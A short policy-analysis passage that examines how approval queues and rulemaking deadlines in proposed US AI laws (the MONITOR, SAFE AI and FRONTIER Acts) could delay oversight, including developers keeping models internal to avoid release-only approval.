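The MONITOR Act could create approval queues like those under the Orange Book and FedRAMP. If approval takes six months and a company produces a new model every three, two more models will be ready by the time the first is approved. AI developers might avoid the delay by keeping their best models for internal use, which an approval requirement limited to release wouldn't cover, just as federal agencies got around FedRAMP's delays. Requiring testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, would prevent this but lengthen the queue.

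Delay could also undermine the laws before they start. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to order an emergency halt would come almost immediately. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but sets no date for the first licence. Once the first verifier is licensed, the largest developers have up to a year to hire one. If the act had become law on 1 January 2027, the rules would have been due on 30 June. If the first licence had followed three months later, these developers could have waited until the end of September 2028 to hire a verifier. This assumes the department would have met its deadline, and CISA has missed its own deadline for incident reporting rules.
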